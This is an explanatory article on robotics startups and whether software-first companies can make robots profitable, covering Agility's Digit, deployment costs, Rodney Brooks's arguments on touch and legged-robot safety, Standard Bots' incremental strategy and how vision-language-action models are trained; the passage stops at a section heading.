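# Robotics startups, hype cycles and the trouble software-first companies have had in making robots pay

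## What a robot company sells, and what software-first means

Robotics startups are young companies that build, program or rent out machines to do physical work, usually with venture capital. Since the 1980s, investors have backed several waves of these companies because they promised flexible robots that could switch between jobs, unlike older factory robots, which repeat one motion for years. Many of the companies closed or found a buyer before they made a profit. Several had expected software to supply most of the value. It is unclear how much that expectation contributed to these outcomes, because companies run by mechanical engineers have failed too, and some robot makers earn steady profits.

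The boldest promise is a general-purpose robot, one that could do many different jobs without being rebuilt or extensively reprogrammed for each. Most robots at work today are far from this.

### Arms, carts and humanoids

A fixed industrial arm is bolted to a factory floor and repeats a task, such as welding the same seams on every car body. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" (an axis is, roughly, a joint or direction of movement). An arm is multipurpose before it is installed, since it can weld or paint depending on its tool and program, but much less so once engineers have built a production line around it. Factories had about 5 million of these machines in 2025 and installed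 more than 600,000 that year.

A wheeled mobile robot carries things across a floor and usually has no arms. In a warehouse, it might bring a tote (a plastic bin of goods) to a packing station. Suppliers shipped about 117,000 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, by the federation's count.

A humanoid has two arms, a torso and usually legs, so that it can reach the places that people reach. So far, its everyday job is to lift a tote off a wheeled robot and set it on a conveyor belt. Digit, made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, does this job commercially. It is only loosely a humanoid, since *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) describes its legs as birdlike and its hands as closer to claws. Humanoids are still rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot,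 that buyers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025. He puts the number actually working in the low thousands and thinks most of the rest went into entertainment.

Robot arms and carts have had paying customers for a long time. *Usability Squared* (Sankaran and Knepper, 2019) lists industrial arms, the Kiva carts in Amazon's warehouses and iRobot's vacuum cleaners as the successful robots of the previous three decades. Each does one narrow kind of work, and the dispute over software is mostly about what kinds of robots could come next.

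### From prototype to paid work

Digit is a convenient robot to follow because its maker, Agility, became a listed company in November 2026 and had to publish its finances. The company came out of a university laboratory in 2015. Contrary Research's *Agility Robotics* traces the prototype stage from Cassie, a pair of walking legs for researchers (2017), to Digit (2019). Investors fund this stage, and early on most of their money goes to engineers' time. Agility had raised more than $390 million in equity by June 2026, according to GeekWire.

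The next step is a pilot, a small trial at a customer's site. In late 2023 the logistics company GXO tried Digit in a warehouse it runs for the clothing brand Spanx in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit moved totes from wheeled robots onto conveyors, and GXO (2023) said success would lead to trials in a wider variety of roles. GXO did not disclose who paid. Suppliers often pay some or all of the cost of a pilot. Sacra's *Onsite Pilots for Factory Automation* reports that Standard Bots, which makes robot arms, offers a free 30-day trial on the customer's floor because manufacturers want to see the arm handle their exact box or weld before they commit money.

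A pilot can go well and still not lead to a contract for years. Amazon invested in Agility in 2022 and piloted its Digit robot. When GeekWire asked in 2026 whether Amazon was an active customer, an Agility spokesperson said the two companies had completed multiple pilots and that Agility looked forward to working with Amazon again once its next model was out. By contrast, Agility Robotics (2026) announced in February 2026 that Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm had signed a rental contract after its pilot.

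Deployment is the stage when the robot does regular work and the customer starts to pay. GXO's pilot became a multi-year contract in June 2024, which GXO (2024) called the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids. The contract is an example of robots-as-a-service, in which the supplier keeps ownership of the robot and charges a regular fee that covers the machine, its software and its maintenance. The customer avoids a large purchase, but the supplier has to find the money to build the robot and then wait years to earn it back. Agility also sells robots outright, with a yearly charge for software and upkeep. Its plans rely heavily on renting, but Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, calculated from the company's filing that 87% of its 2025 sales came from machines sold outright.

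Somewhere between pilot and deployment, a good deal of work appears that a prototype never needed.

Manufacturing is the obvious part. A team that can build five robots by hand still has to learn to build hundreds to the same standard and get parts on time. Agility's factory in Salem, Oregon, is designed to build up to 10,000 robots a year, according to The Robot Report. Schrug (2022), in *5 mistakes robotics startups should avoid*, warns that moving from prototype to production requires different skills and takes far longer than founders expect.

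Certification means satisfying outsiders that the machine is safe. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes an inspection at an online retailer's warehouse, where a test laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety regulator checked Digit for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. The company presents the pass as proof that Digit is ready for real-world work. That is a generous reading because, as the company also acknowledges, such an approval covers a single site, and some of the work must be repeated for every new building. Legged robots are a further difficulty because a balancing robot falls over if it loses power, whereas an arm stops. In July 2025 the industry was still writing a safety standard for such robots, with Agility leading the effort, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

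Integration is the work of fitting a robot to a particular site. For a factory arm, *the real cost of robotics* lists a heavy pedestal, a cage, an emergency stop, safety sensors and a gripper or other tool for the end of the arm. Someone must also connect the robot to the other machines and test the whole system. Customers often hire specialist firms, called system integrators, to do this work. One interviewee in *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) said integration costs four to five times the price of the robot. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) is more cautious, saying that it sometimes costs that much. Changes at the site can add to the cost. In an example from the 2024 work, an integrator designed a system, returned to install it, and found that a pole now stood in the robot's path.

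Humanoid makers say their machines escape much of this. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, said during the GXO pilot that there was no need to redesign the warehouse, and GXO did keep its conveyors and wheeled robots. But somebody still had to map the building, define the robot's task and link it to the systems around it. Digit uses QR codes to find its exact position, and it coordinates with other makers' wheeled robots through signals between cloud systems. Agility promises that its next model, Digit v5, will be able to work next to people without barriers.

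A robot needs repair and support for as long as it lasts. Robots drop things, lose their place and stop, and when a person has to help, it is called an intervention. The helper may walk over to the robot or steer it from a distance through its cameras, which is called teleoperation. Either way, the helper has to be paid. Teleoperation can be a cheap way to rescue a stuck robot, but it can also make the robot look more capable than it is, because bystanders may not be able to tell that a person is steering. Customers contribute labour too. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, told Fortune (2024) that warehouse workers who used to do the lifting were becoming managers of the robots and needed new training.

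Claims about "deployment" need careful reading. Agility reported nine customer sites in its September 2026 filing, while Nexithon Technologies counts one deployment that a customer has confirmed, with three robots at Agility's main customer. Agility's revenue is more consistent with the smaller count. The company took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. At the planned rental rate for Digit v5, about $8,500 a month, that sum would cover three to four robots for six months. Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots, but it depends on milestones the company has yet to meet.

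### Three senses of software-first

People who call a robot company "software-first" may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

A company may be called software-first because its founders wrote code before they built machines. Founders' training is easy to look up, but its significance is hard to interpret. Sankaran and Knepper observed that most founders of the many robotics companies that failed in the 2010s were roboticists, whose work combines mechanics, electronics and programming. They thought these founders lacked knowledge of the farms, hospitals or building sites where they hoped to sell.

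"Software-first" may mean that a company buys its hardware. Schrug complains that many startups write their software first and treat the robot as "an afterthought", picked for cost and availability. But she also tells startups not to design their own arm when an existing one can do the task, because established makers have spent decades improving theirs. So buying a robot doesn't in itself show whether a company takes hardware seriously.

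"Software-first" may also mean a belief that the value in robotics will lie in the software. The investor Shahin Farshchi argued for this in IEEE Spectrum by comparing robots to video game consoles. People remember Super Mario, he wrote, but not how the Nintendo console's graphics hardware compared with Sega's. If robots go the same way, the machines will become interchangeable and the profit will go to whoever writes the best programs for them.

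A company can fit one of these descriptions and miss the others. Imagine a firm of mechanical engineers who buy standard arms and make their money from knowing a great deal about welding. They have bought in their hardware, and in no other respect are they software-first. Agility is a real and messier case. Hurst took a degree in mechanical engineering before his doctorate in robotics, according to Agility Robotics' *Investor Relations*, and the company runs its own factory and owns many of Digit's most valuable hardware systems. But GXO's announcement of the 2023 pilot described a robot that software updates could easily adapt to other warehouse tasks, which is a good part of the belief about value. (Johnson, who joined as chief executive in 2024, came from Microsoft and Qualcomm by way of an augmented-reality company. Anyone who classified Agility by its chief executive's CV would get a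 different answer from anyone who used its founder's.)

A software-first company is most usefully defined as one that expects its advantage to come from software and so decides to buy in or simplify the machine. A hardware-first company expects its advantage to come from the machine's design and manufacture. Agility is closer to the hardware-first end.

The software-first position is attractive mostly because software costs so little to copy. Suppose a product costs F to develop and c for each copy after that. The average cost of n copies is then F/n + c. For a program, c is close to zero because each copy needs only a little server time and customer support. The average cost therefore falls close to zero as sales grow, which is how software companies become so profitable. A robot's c includes motors, sensors, a battery, assembly labor, delivery, installation and years of service, and the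 average cost can't fall below c however many robots the company sells.

Parts get cheaper in volume, and Agility's plan depends on this. It aims to cut the cost of parts by four fifths once it builds 10,000 robots a year. Software-first founders are also right that a software improvement can reach every robot in the field overnight at almost no expense. But as Schrug points out, if each installation needs engineers on site for days, the supply of qualified engineers limits how fast a company can grow, however good its software is. A company that rents out its robots must also build each one before earning anything from it.

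### Profit, and ways of missing it

"Failed" is about as slippery a word as "deployed", because a robot company can miss a profit at several levels.

Gross margin is the share of sales left after paying for the parts, assembly labour and delivery of the goods sold. A company with a negative gross margin loses money on what it sells before it pays its researchers. Sankar calculates that Agility's cost of goods in 2025 was 2.5 times its sales, a gross margin of about minus 150%. Such figures are common when a factory is nearly idle, so they are weak evidence of what the same robot would cost to make in large numbers.

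Operating profit is what remains after also subtracting the costs of research, marketing and administration. Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). A company can have a healthy gross margin and still run out of money if it sells too few robots to pay for its engineers.

Venture capitalists care most about a different kind of success, a profitable sale of the company. They make money if somebody buys their shares for more than they paid, even if the company has never earned anything. Agility went public by merging with a listed shell company that had raised cash for such a purpose. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion, more than six times the equity it had raised by June,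 and that its shares opened at $11.26 against a deal price of $10. Shareholders in the shell company could take their cash back before the merger, and only about $164 million of the roughly $420 million it had raised from the public stayed in. Still, an early investor in Agility could show a large gain on paper in the same year that the company reported its huge loss. The reverse also happens when a company sells a robot that its customers like, at a fair margin, but closes because its next round of funding falls through.

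There are three competing explanations for why some robot companies never made a profit. The first is that companies fail when their machines cost too much to build, install and maintain, or do work that too few customers will pay for. The second is that earlier robots weren't intelligent enough to handle ordinary variation in objects and places, in which case better AI would remove the main obstacle. The third is that funding comes in hype cycles, where expectations and investment run ahead of what the technology can do and then collapse, taking sound companies down along with weak ones.

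## The view that hardware, deployment and the choice of job decide

Rodney Brooks is the best-known defender of the idea that robot companies succeed or fail because of their hardware, how they install it and which jobs they choose for it. His companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots with a roughly human upper body, and he now builds wheeled warehouse robots at Robust.AI. He therefore has both long experience and a stake in the argument. Investors he has pitched to have asked why he is building robots with wheels when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years.

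In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks starts from the makers' sales pitch that a humanoid should be able to step into a person's job without anyone rearranging the workplace. To do that, it must handle objects about as well as a person does, and if it can't, there is little reason to give it a human shape. Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will soon have this dexterity "pure fantasy thinking".

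### Touch, and the data that leave it out

His first premise is that human skill depends on touch and force. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She can still see the match and has feeling in the rest of her hand and her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

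According to the research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in it. Other nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register how hard the hand is pushing.

The second premise is that the data used to train humanoids contain almost no information about touch. Figure, a Californian humanoid company, announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video of people doing chores. Tesla had its workers wear helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras. Other groups use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through hundreds of repetitions of a task and a neural network learns to copy the movements, but that person feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.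 Brooks borrows a list of the resulting limits from Benjie Holson, then his colleague at Robust.AI: no force feedback at the wrists, little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing, no sense of touch, and a precision of one to three centimetres. A robot with those limits can fold towels but would struggle to do up a shirt button.

Brooks argues that engineers had carefully prepared the huge datasets from which neural networks learned speech, images and language without explicit instruction. Speech recognisers receive sound that other programs have cut into short frames and split into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks have a built-in structure that lets them recognise a cat equally well anywhere in the picture. Language models work on text, and writing is an old technology for storing speech. Nobody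 has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so a network that learns from video has to infer forces that no one measured.

Brooks adds that companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. The usual method produces a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) stood by both complaints but conceded that a further argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, might not hold up.

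The weakest step in the argument is from "people rely on touch" to "robots must". A reader called Oliver, who described his own manipulation research, challenged it in a comment under the essay. He wrote that the woman with the numb fingertips had relied on touch all her life, yet still found another way to light the match in about 20 seconds, and might have got back to her old speed with practice. His own robot hands handle objects for long periods without sensors, because their soft material moulds itself around whatever they hold. He still agreed with Brooks about humanoids. When another reader suggested using other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he had no objection and that his target was training from ordinary colour cameras alone, which is much narrower than his title suggests.

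Much of the argument would not apply to a company that added touch sensors to its robots, and such sensors now exist. It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with about 1,000 touch-sensing points per fingertip, which matches Brooks's figure for people. But the best such hands often cost over $50,000 each, so a pair can cost more than the rest of the robot. According to Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), no company has yet made such tiny sensors durable enough for heavy use. It Can Think expects good hands for a few thousand dollars within five years. If that happens, a software-first company could buy the hands it needs, though it would still have to collect the touch data.

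### A machine that falls when it stops

Brooks also objects to legs because the energy a walking robot carries rises much faster than its size. Making a robot s times larger in every direction multiplies its volume and mass by s³, so limbs moving at the same speed carry s³ times the energy. A robot 1.5 times as tall has about 3.4 times as much energy in its limbs, and one twice as tall has eight times as much. Brooks thinks the true figure is higher, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by s², so the larger robot needs disproportionately thick legs. If a robot twice as tall topples, it lands with 16 times the energy, because it is eight times heavier and falls twice as far.

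This makes videos of people standing happily beside child-sized robots poor evidence that full-sized ones are safe. A robot that starts to lose its balance also drives its legs hard to recover, so if it falls anyway, its legs are moving fast. When one reader proposed cutting the motors at that moment, Brooks replied that the energy would still be in the limbs, "like an axe falling on you". He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, and says he was once much too close to a Digit when it fell.

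Legged robots need power to stay balanced, so they can't rely on the ordinary emergency stop, a red button that cuts power to the motors. Even a robot arm needs something to hold its joints when the power goes off. People often worked under the arms of Baxter, one of Brooks's earlier factory robots, so his engineers designed a circuit that used the current generated by a sinking arm's own motors to brake it without outside power.

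"If you activate the emergency stop on a humanoid, it falls over," Mike Wilson of the Manufacturing Technology Centre, a British research organisation, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Are Humanoid Robots about to take over carmaking?*. A robot could lower itself to the ground before shutting down, but that takes power and a working control system, and people press the button when they can't count on either. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of humanoid maker Agility, telling a trade-show audience that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button".

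In June 2026, ISO still listed the safety standard that the industry was writing in July 2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft. It will cover only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

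In the meantime, companies make trade-offs. Agility keeps its working robots inside safety enclosures, so the customer still has to arrange some of the floor around the robot. Others make their robots light, but Brooks objects that a light robot can't carry much and certainly can't support an elderly person getting out of bed. Wheels solve the falling problem, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

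Some faults appear only after a robot has been at work for a while. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, described one to Understanding AI (2026). After some time in the field, a few robots began to fall when they crouched because one leg would fail, but the leg worked perfectly if the robot stood up again. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing a little as the robot walked. After thousands of steps, it had flexed enough that crouching pulled a cable out of its connection and straightening the leg pushed it back in.

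No demonstration would have revealed this fault, and a more intelligent robot would still have fallen over. A company that buys its robots from someone else also depends on the supplier to fix such faults. The G1, a popular and cheap humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down, according to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Unitree economises on components, so other humanoids may do better. But a software company that buys G1s can't fix the overheating with software and has to wait for Unitree to improve the motors.

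A company can hold the hardware view and still buy parts from others. In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots*, Brooks tells robot makers to use motors and battery cells that other industries already buy by the million. The first batch of Roombas was 70,000 machines, but most robot makers start with a few a month and have no power over suppliers.

His second piece of advice is not to rely on customers changing their buildings to suit the robot. Nobody at his company may say that the customer "can just" do something. Outsiders have suggested that his warehouses lay rubber floors, put QR codes on every pillar or give forklifts a separate floor. Each change would help the robot but delay the installation and reduce the customer's return. Laboratories don't face this problem. Brooks observes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* that graduate students will nurse a robot through a demonstration,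 but at a customer's site only the customer is there to help it. He thinks it takes ten years or more to get from a laboratory demonstration to a customer's site.

### Small steps

If a robot that can do anything is a long way off, a company might do better to pick a job that a robot can do now. Evan Beard, chief executive of the robot-arm maker Standard Bots, makes this case in *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (2026), an essay he wrote with the investor and writer Packy McCormick. Beard wants to sell robots for one job after another and learn from each, whereas believers in a "giant leap" stay in the laboratory until their model can do almost any job.

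Beard ranks jobs by variability, the range of tasks, surroundings and odd cases that a robot must cope with. A job scores low if the robot handles identical parts in a fixed place, behind a cage, and stops when something goes wrong. It scores higher if the parts differ, the lighting changes, people walk past, or the robot has to work out what an instruction means and recover from its own mistakes. An arm that replays a recorded movement for years is at the bottom of the ranking. A McDonald's worker who moves from burgers to fries to the till to the mop is near the top. He thinks nearly all valuable work lies between the two, and that there is no threshold a robot must cross before it becomes useful.

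Robots at the bottom of the scale do make money. FANUC, the Japanese arm maker, has sales of about $6 billion a year, although its customers often have to hire specialists to reprogram an arm when the job changes. Standard Bots works slightly further up the scale. Beard reports more than 300 robots at customers including NASA and Lockheed Martin, and a revenue run rate (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) of $24 million at the end of 2025. These are the company's own figures, published by a chief executive who wants customers and investors, and they don't show whether it makes a profit. Still, $24 million is about 13 times Agility's actual sales in 2025.

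A typical step is driving screws. A conventional arm needs every screw in exactly the right place. Beard's robot moves the screwdriver about until it senses the tip drop into the slot, and tries again if the tip slips. Once the robot can do this, Standard Bots can sell it for other jobs that involve screws.

A new installation may succeed only 95% of the time, which would mean 50 failures on a task the robot performs 1,000 times a day. Most factories would send it back. Standard Bots has people ready to take over by teleoperation, and it trains the model on recordings of those rescues. The customer pays for the robot while it collects this data. Beard considers the recordings the most useful data because they come from situations the robot can't handle. He says failures fall close to zero within weeks, but he publishes no measurements.

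McCormick and Beard share Brooks's doubts about video. They cite experiments by Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien, who showed more than 2,200 people instructional videos of skills such as juggling and moonwalking. The viewers grew more confident but hardly improved. Beard responds by building nearly everything except the bearings and chips himself, directly against Brooks's advice on parts. He explains that older arms move to the position they are given and hit anything in the way at full force. His arms measure the twisting force at each joint and take a new command 100 times a second. He also estimates that a company needs 100 to 1,000 times as much training data if the data come from a different machine. He gives no source for that figure, which favours companies that make their own arms.

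Beard trains vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, and then shrinks them for particular jobs. Brooks puts more faith in mechanical design. His favourite example is the suction gripper, whose soft cups bend to fit a package. Packaging firms help by choosing plastics that the suction won't tear. Because the gripper's shape does what a human hand does by touch, Brooks accepts that training on visual data alone may be good enough for it.

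Wilson told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that humanoids make sense in existing factories for manual tasks such as unloading fixtures, where a human-sized robot avoids expensive rebuilding. In a new factory, he would design the line for simpler, cheaper robots.

Some narrow jobs have very small markets. A farm asked Standard Bots for a robot to take cows' temperatures, and Beard puts the whole American market for it at about a thousand robots. A market that small can't support much research of its own, so his strategy depends on each job making the next one cheaper. He thinks this is happening but offers only his impression as evidence. If little of the work carries over from one job to the next, Standard Bots will be a respectable but modest-sized integrator that makes its own arms. If a great deal does, it will be on its way to the general-purpose robot that the giant-leap companies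 also want.

### Robots that worked and didn't sell

A company can also build a reliable machine for a job that nobody wants to hand over. Sankaran and Knepper argued in 2019 that most of the robotics companies that failed in the preceding decade had done this. The companies had built the technology, but "they were selling something that people didn't want", which investors call a lack of product-market fit.

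The claim is plausible but thinly supported. Sankaran and Knepper back it with two references and no count of companies. The category's boundaries are also unclear. Brooks describes hospital robots that carry dirty sheets and dishes so that nurses don't have to, but that may also park in front of the lifts or block a corridor when staff are rushing a patient to treatment. The nurses come to resent them. One could say that the hospital didn't want the product, or equally that it would have wanted a robot that could recognise when to get out of the way.

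Sankaran and Knepper propose better software as the remedy. They admire how cloud computing lets somebody with basic training assemble a large web service from ready-made parts, and they want the same for robots, so that people who know farming or building could make their own. Their argument therefore counts against roboticists who guess at other people's needs, but it gives no reason to expect less from software.

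### If the models get better

Supporters of AI-driven robots have a good answer to much of this, which is that a robot that learned quickly would need less integration. Understanding AI reports that the robot is usually the smaller part of the bill. If a deployment costs $100,000 and the arm accounts for $40,000 of that, halving the price of the arm saves $20,000, while halving everything else saves $30,000. On those numbers, a company that wants cheaper deployments should work on its robots' intelligence before their motors. Quicker learning would also make small jobs worth automating.

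There are signs that robots are becoming quicker to train for new tasks. In May 2026 a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot pick boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It was slow, at about 40 seconds a box, and needed training for every new product, but Galbot said the training took five minutes. In August the startup Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon announced the same capability for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. These are the companies' own announcements, and a robot that has learned a task in a laboratory still needs more work before it can do a paid job.

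Brooks's essay cited 15 household tasks, collected by Holson, as examples of what humanoids couldn't do. About three and a half months after Holson published the list, the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, including peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. Its robots succeeded 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person, and the sock task alone required about eight hours of training data. No employer would pay for robots this slow and unreliable, but Physical Intelligence achieved these results with the teleoperated training that Brooks had dismissed, and much sooner than Holson expected.

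Brooks might fairly answer that ten tasks, each trained separately, do not amount to general dexterity. His arguments about falling are harder to rebut. A better controller may make falls rarer, but it can't make the robot lighter or keep it standing without power, and it would not have held Agility's cable in place. Understanding AI makes a similar point about legs and adds that neural networks also make deployment harder, because engineers struggle to work out why one has failed.

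Beard doubts that anyone can build a general model without data from working robots, but he takes seriously the possibility that several companies will. He notes that at least four laboratories now sell language models of roughly equal ability, and he expects robot models to go the same way. McCormick and Beard conclude that the power would then lie with whichever company already had the customers, since it could buy its model from the lowest bidder. This reverses the software-first argument by making intelligence the cheap part that a company buys in. The argument is a reasonable hedge for Standard Bots, but it concedes a good deal, because better models would have opened up the new jobs for which Beard's company sold the robot arms.

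## The view that earlier robots lacked intelligence

The best argument for the software side starts with teleoperation. If a person can tidy a room by steering an existing robot through its cameras, then the robot's arms, motors and cameras are good enough for the job. A robot that can't do the same job alone lacks the ability to control them.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says his company trains models for other firms' robots because earlier robots lacked intelligence. He explained this in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. He said that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago, but that "the really important caveat is 'if teleoperated.'"

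### What a steered robot proves

Stanford's PR1 is a good example. Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger, two graduate students, built this two-armed robot on wheels in Kenneth Salisbury's personal robotics programme in about 2008. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of it cleaning up a room, unloading a dishwasher, feeding someone and bringing a beer. Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics* describes the prototype as remotely controlled, with more autonomy to come. Viewers couldn't easily tell whether a person was steering, and the robotics blog Hizook complained that it had never received a satisfactory answer.

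The team decided how strong PR1 should be by looking at household objects such as a frying pan and a jug of milk. Springs carried the weight of the arms, as they carry the weight of a garage door, so the motors only had to move the arms and could be weak enough to be safe around people. Each arm could still hold about 12 pounds (5 kg).

The PR1 had unloaded a dishwasher with a person steering it. Its successor, the PR2, could open a door, enter a room and plug itself in without help, but only if the door had no self-closing spring and nothing stood in front of the socket, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014). The comparison suggests that household robots were limited more by autonomous control than by motors.

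A robot can be capable of a job but far too slow at it. If it is slow when a person controls it, software that copies the person perfectly will be slow too. But some of the slowness comes from the remote control itself, because, as Generalist points out, operators work with a delay, a poor view and no sense of force. The company reported in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model could work faster than the demonstrations it had learned from, and that it folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. So a robot's body may be able to work faster than it does under teleoperation. A robot also doesn't have to match a person's speed, since one that works nonstop at a third of that speed does as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

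If an operator can do a job through a robot without feeling what it touches, the job evidently doesn't require a robot with a sense of touch. For such jobs, this is a better reply to Brooks than anything about future sensors. But the operator knows roughly how hard to grip a glass from a lifetime of handling dishes, and software has to get that knowledge from somewhere. The argument also doesn't cover jobs that the operator can't do through the robot, though Hausman thinks there are plenty that the operator can. He says robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables years ago, and he agreed with his interviewer that better hands raise the limit on what robots could do but don't fix the lack of intelligence that keeps them below it.

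This view is weakest on cost. The PR1 prototype cost $50,000, and Salisbury estimated that mass use would bring this down to between $10,000 and $15,000. Instead, the PR2 went on sale at $400,000, according to Scientific American's *Open-source personal robotics seeks a community to make it affordable*. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Patel that he worked with a PR2 in 2014, later bought arms for his Berkeley laboratory at $30,000, and now uses arms that cost about $3,000 each. The PR2's price isn't directly comparable because it was a whole robot with two arms, but the price of the arms alone fell about tenfold.

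Levine credits software with part of it. A factory arm that repeats a motion without seeing what it is doing has to be very precise, but a robot that can see its errors can correct for a cheap arm. If he is right, better software can make up for poor hardware, which would be a major advantage for software-first companies. It also suggests that the robot hardware of 2008 wasn't ready to sell, however well it performed in videos.

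In an online forum thread, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one commenter argued that if cheap software could steer a robot exactly as well as a person can, there would be billions of such robots within a few years. Another replied that the obstacle is the return on investment, because people are still cheaper than robots for many jobs. A teleoperated robot saves no labour, since its operator needs a wage. Software could remove that wage, but somebody would still have to pay for the machine, its installation and its repairs. PR1's videos don't show these costs or whether the arms would last through a year of dishwasher chores.

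The history of hospital robots is better evidence because these robots did paid work. HelpMate, a robot shaped roughly like a refrigerator, began carrying linen and meals for paying hospitals in 1991. In a research report for investors, Colossus says that later companies used the same basic form and rental model for 30 years, but their robots didn't become widespread. It blames software that couldn't handle crowded lifts and blocked corridors. Low demand would also explain this history, as Sankaran and Knepper might say. Colossus also says that the first Roomba, with simple sensors and random navigation, outsold vacuum cleaners that were more expensive because of their mapping software.

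### How a vision-language-action model learns

Engineers program a conventional arm by saving one position after another. For jobs that vary, they tried to write rules for each case, but Hausman says the world has far too many cases. They also divided the work among separate programs. One found an object, such as a glass, a second planned a path to it and a third moved the arm. Researchers later replaced each program with a neural network but kept the divisions, which Hausman thinks were the mistake. If the first program passes on only the position of a glass, for example, the third can't account for the glass being wet.

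Physical Intelligence compares writing code for a movement to teaching someone the violin by explaining how to play it. Even an expert's instructions are only a starting point, and the student has to practise.

A vision-language-action model replaces all three programs with a single network. Its developers usually begin with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web and can answer questions about a picture. They often use an existing one. Physical Intelligence based its π0.7 model on Google's open Gemma3, which has four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Such a model can recognise a mug and guess what might happen on a floor beside a "slippery" sign, but it can't yet move a robot.

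The developers then add a smaller network, which they call the action expert, to produce the movements. In π0.7, this network has 860 million parameters. To train it, people steer robots through tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the commands sent to the arms. The network learns to produce the commands from the images and the instruction. Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg says most of the company's training data is now robot data it collected itself.

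The model predicts a short run of movements, typically 50 time steps covering a second or two. In symbols, it learns the probability distribution

p(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊₄₉ | oₜ, ℓ),

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, ℓ is the instruction and each a is a set of commands to the motors. It learns a distribution because a task often has several good solutions. If half the operators reach to the left of a cup and half to the right, a model that learned only the average path would hit the cup.

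Physical Intelligence's models choose from this distribution using flow matching. Training mixes a recorded run of movements a with random numbers ε, in a proportion τ between 0 and 1, to get x = τa + (1 − τ)ε. The network receives x and is trained to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. If the recorded command for a joint is 30 degrees and the random number is −10, then halfway between them x is 10 and the correct output is 40. In use, the robot starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps in the directions the network gives, which turn the noise into a smooth movement. The robot carries out part of this movement, takes a new observation and repeats the process.

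For a long job, the model first breaks the instruction into smaller ones, so "clean the kitchen" might become "pick up the plate". The model Patel saw in 2025 had only about a second of memory. By March 2026, Physical Intelligence had added longer memory for tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

Fine-tuning adapts the general model to a particular robot or job by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. When Physical Intelligence released its π0 model openly in 2025, it expected most users to fine-tune it with small or medium amounts of data from their own machines. The robot can also practise through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

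Nobody writes down a path for the arm at any stage. To change the job, the company collects new examples instead of calling back a programmer. Some of the robots' behaviour is unplanned. Levine describes a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. The disadvantage, Hausman admits, is that his company can't predict what a finished model will be able to do and has to test it.

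### One model, many robots

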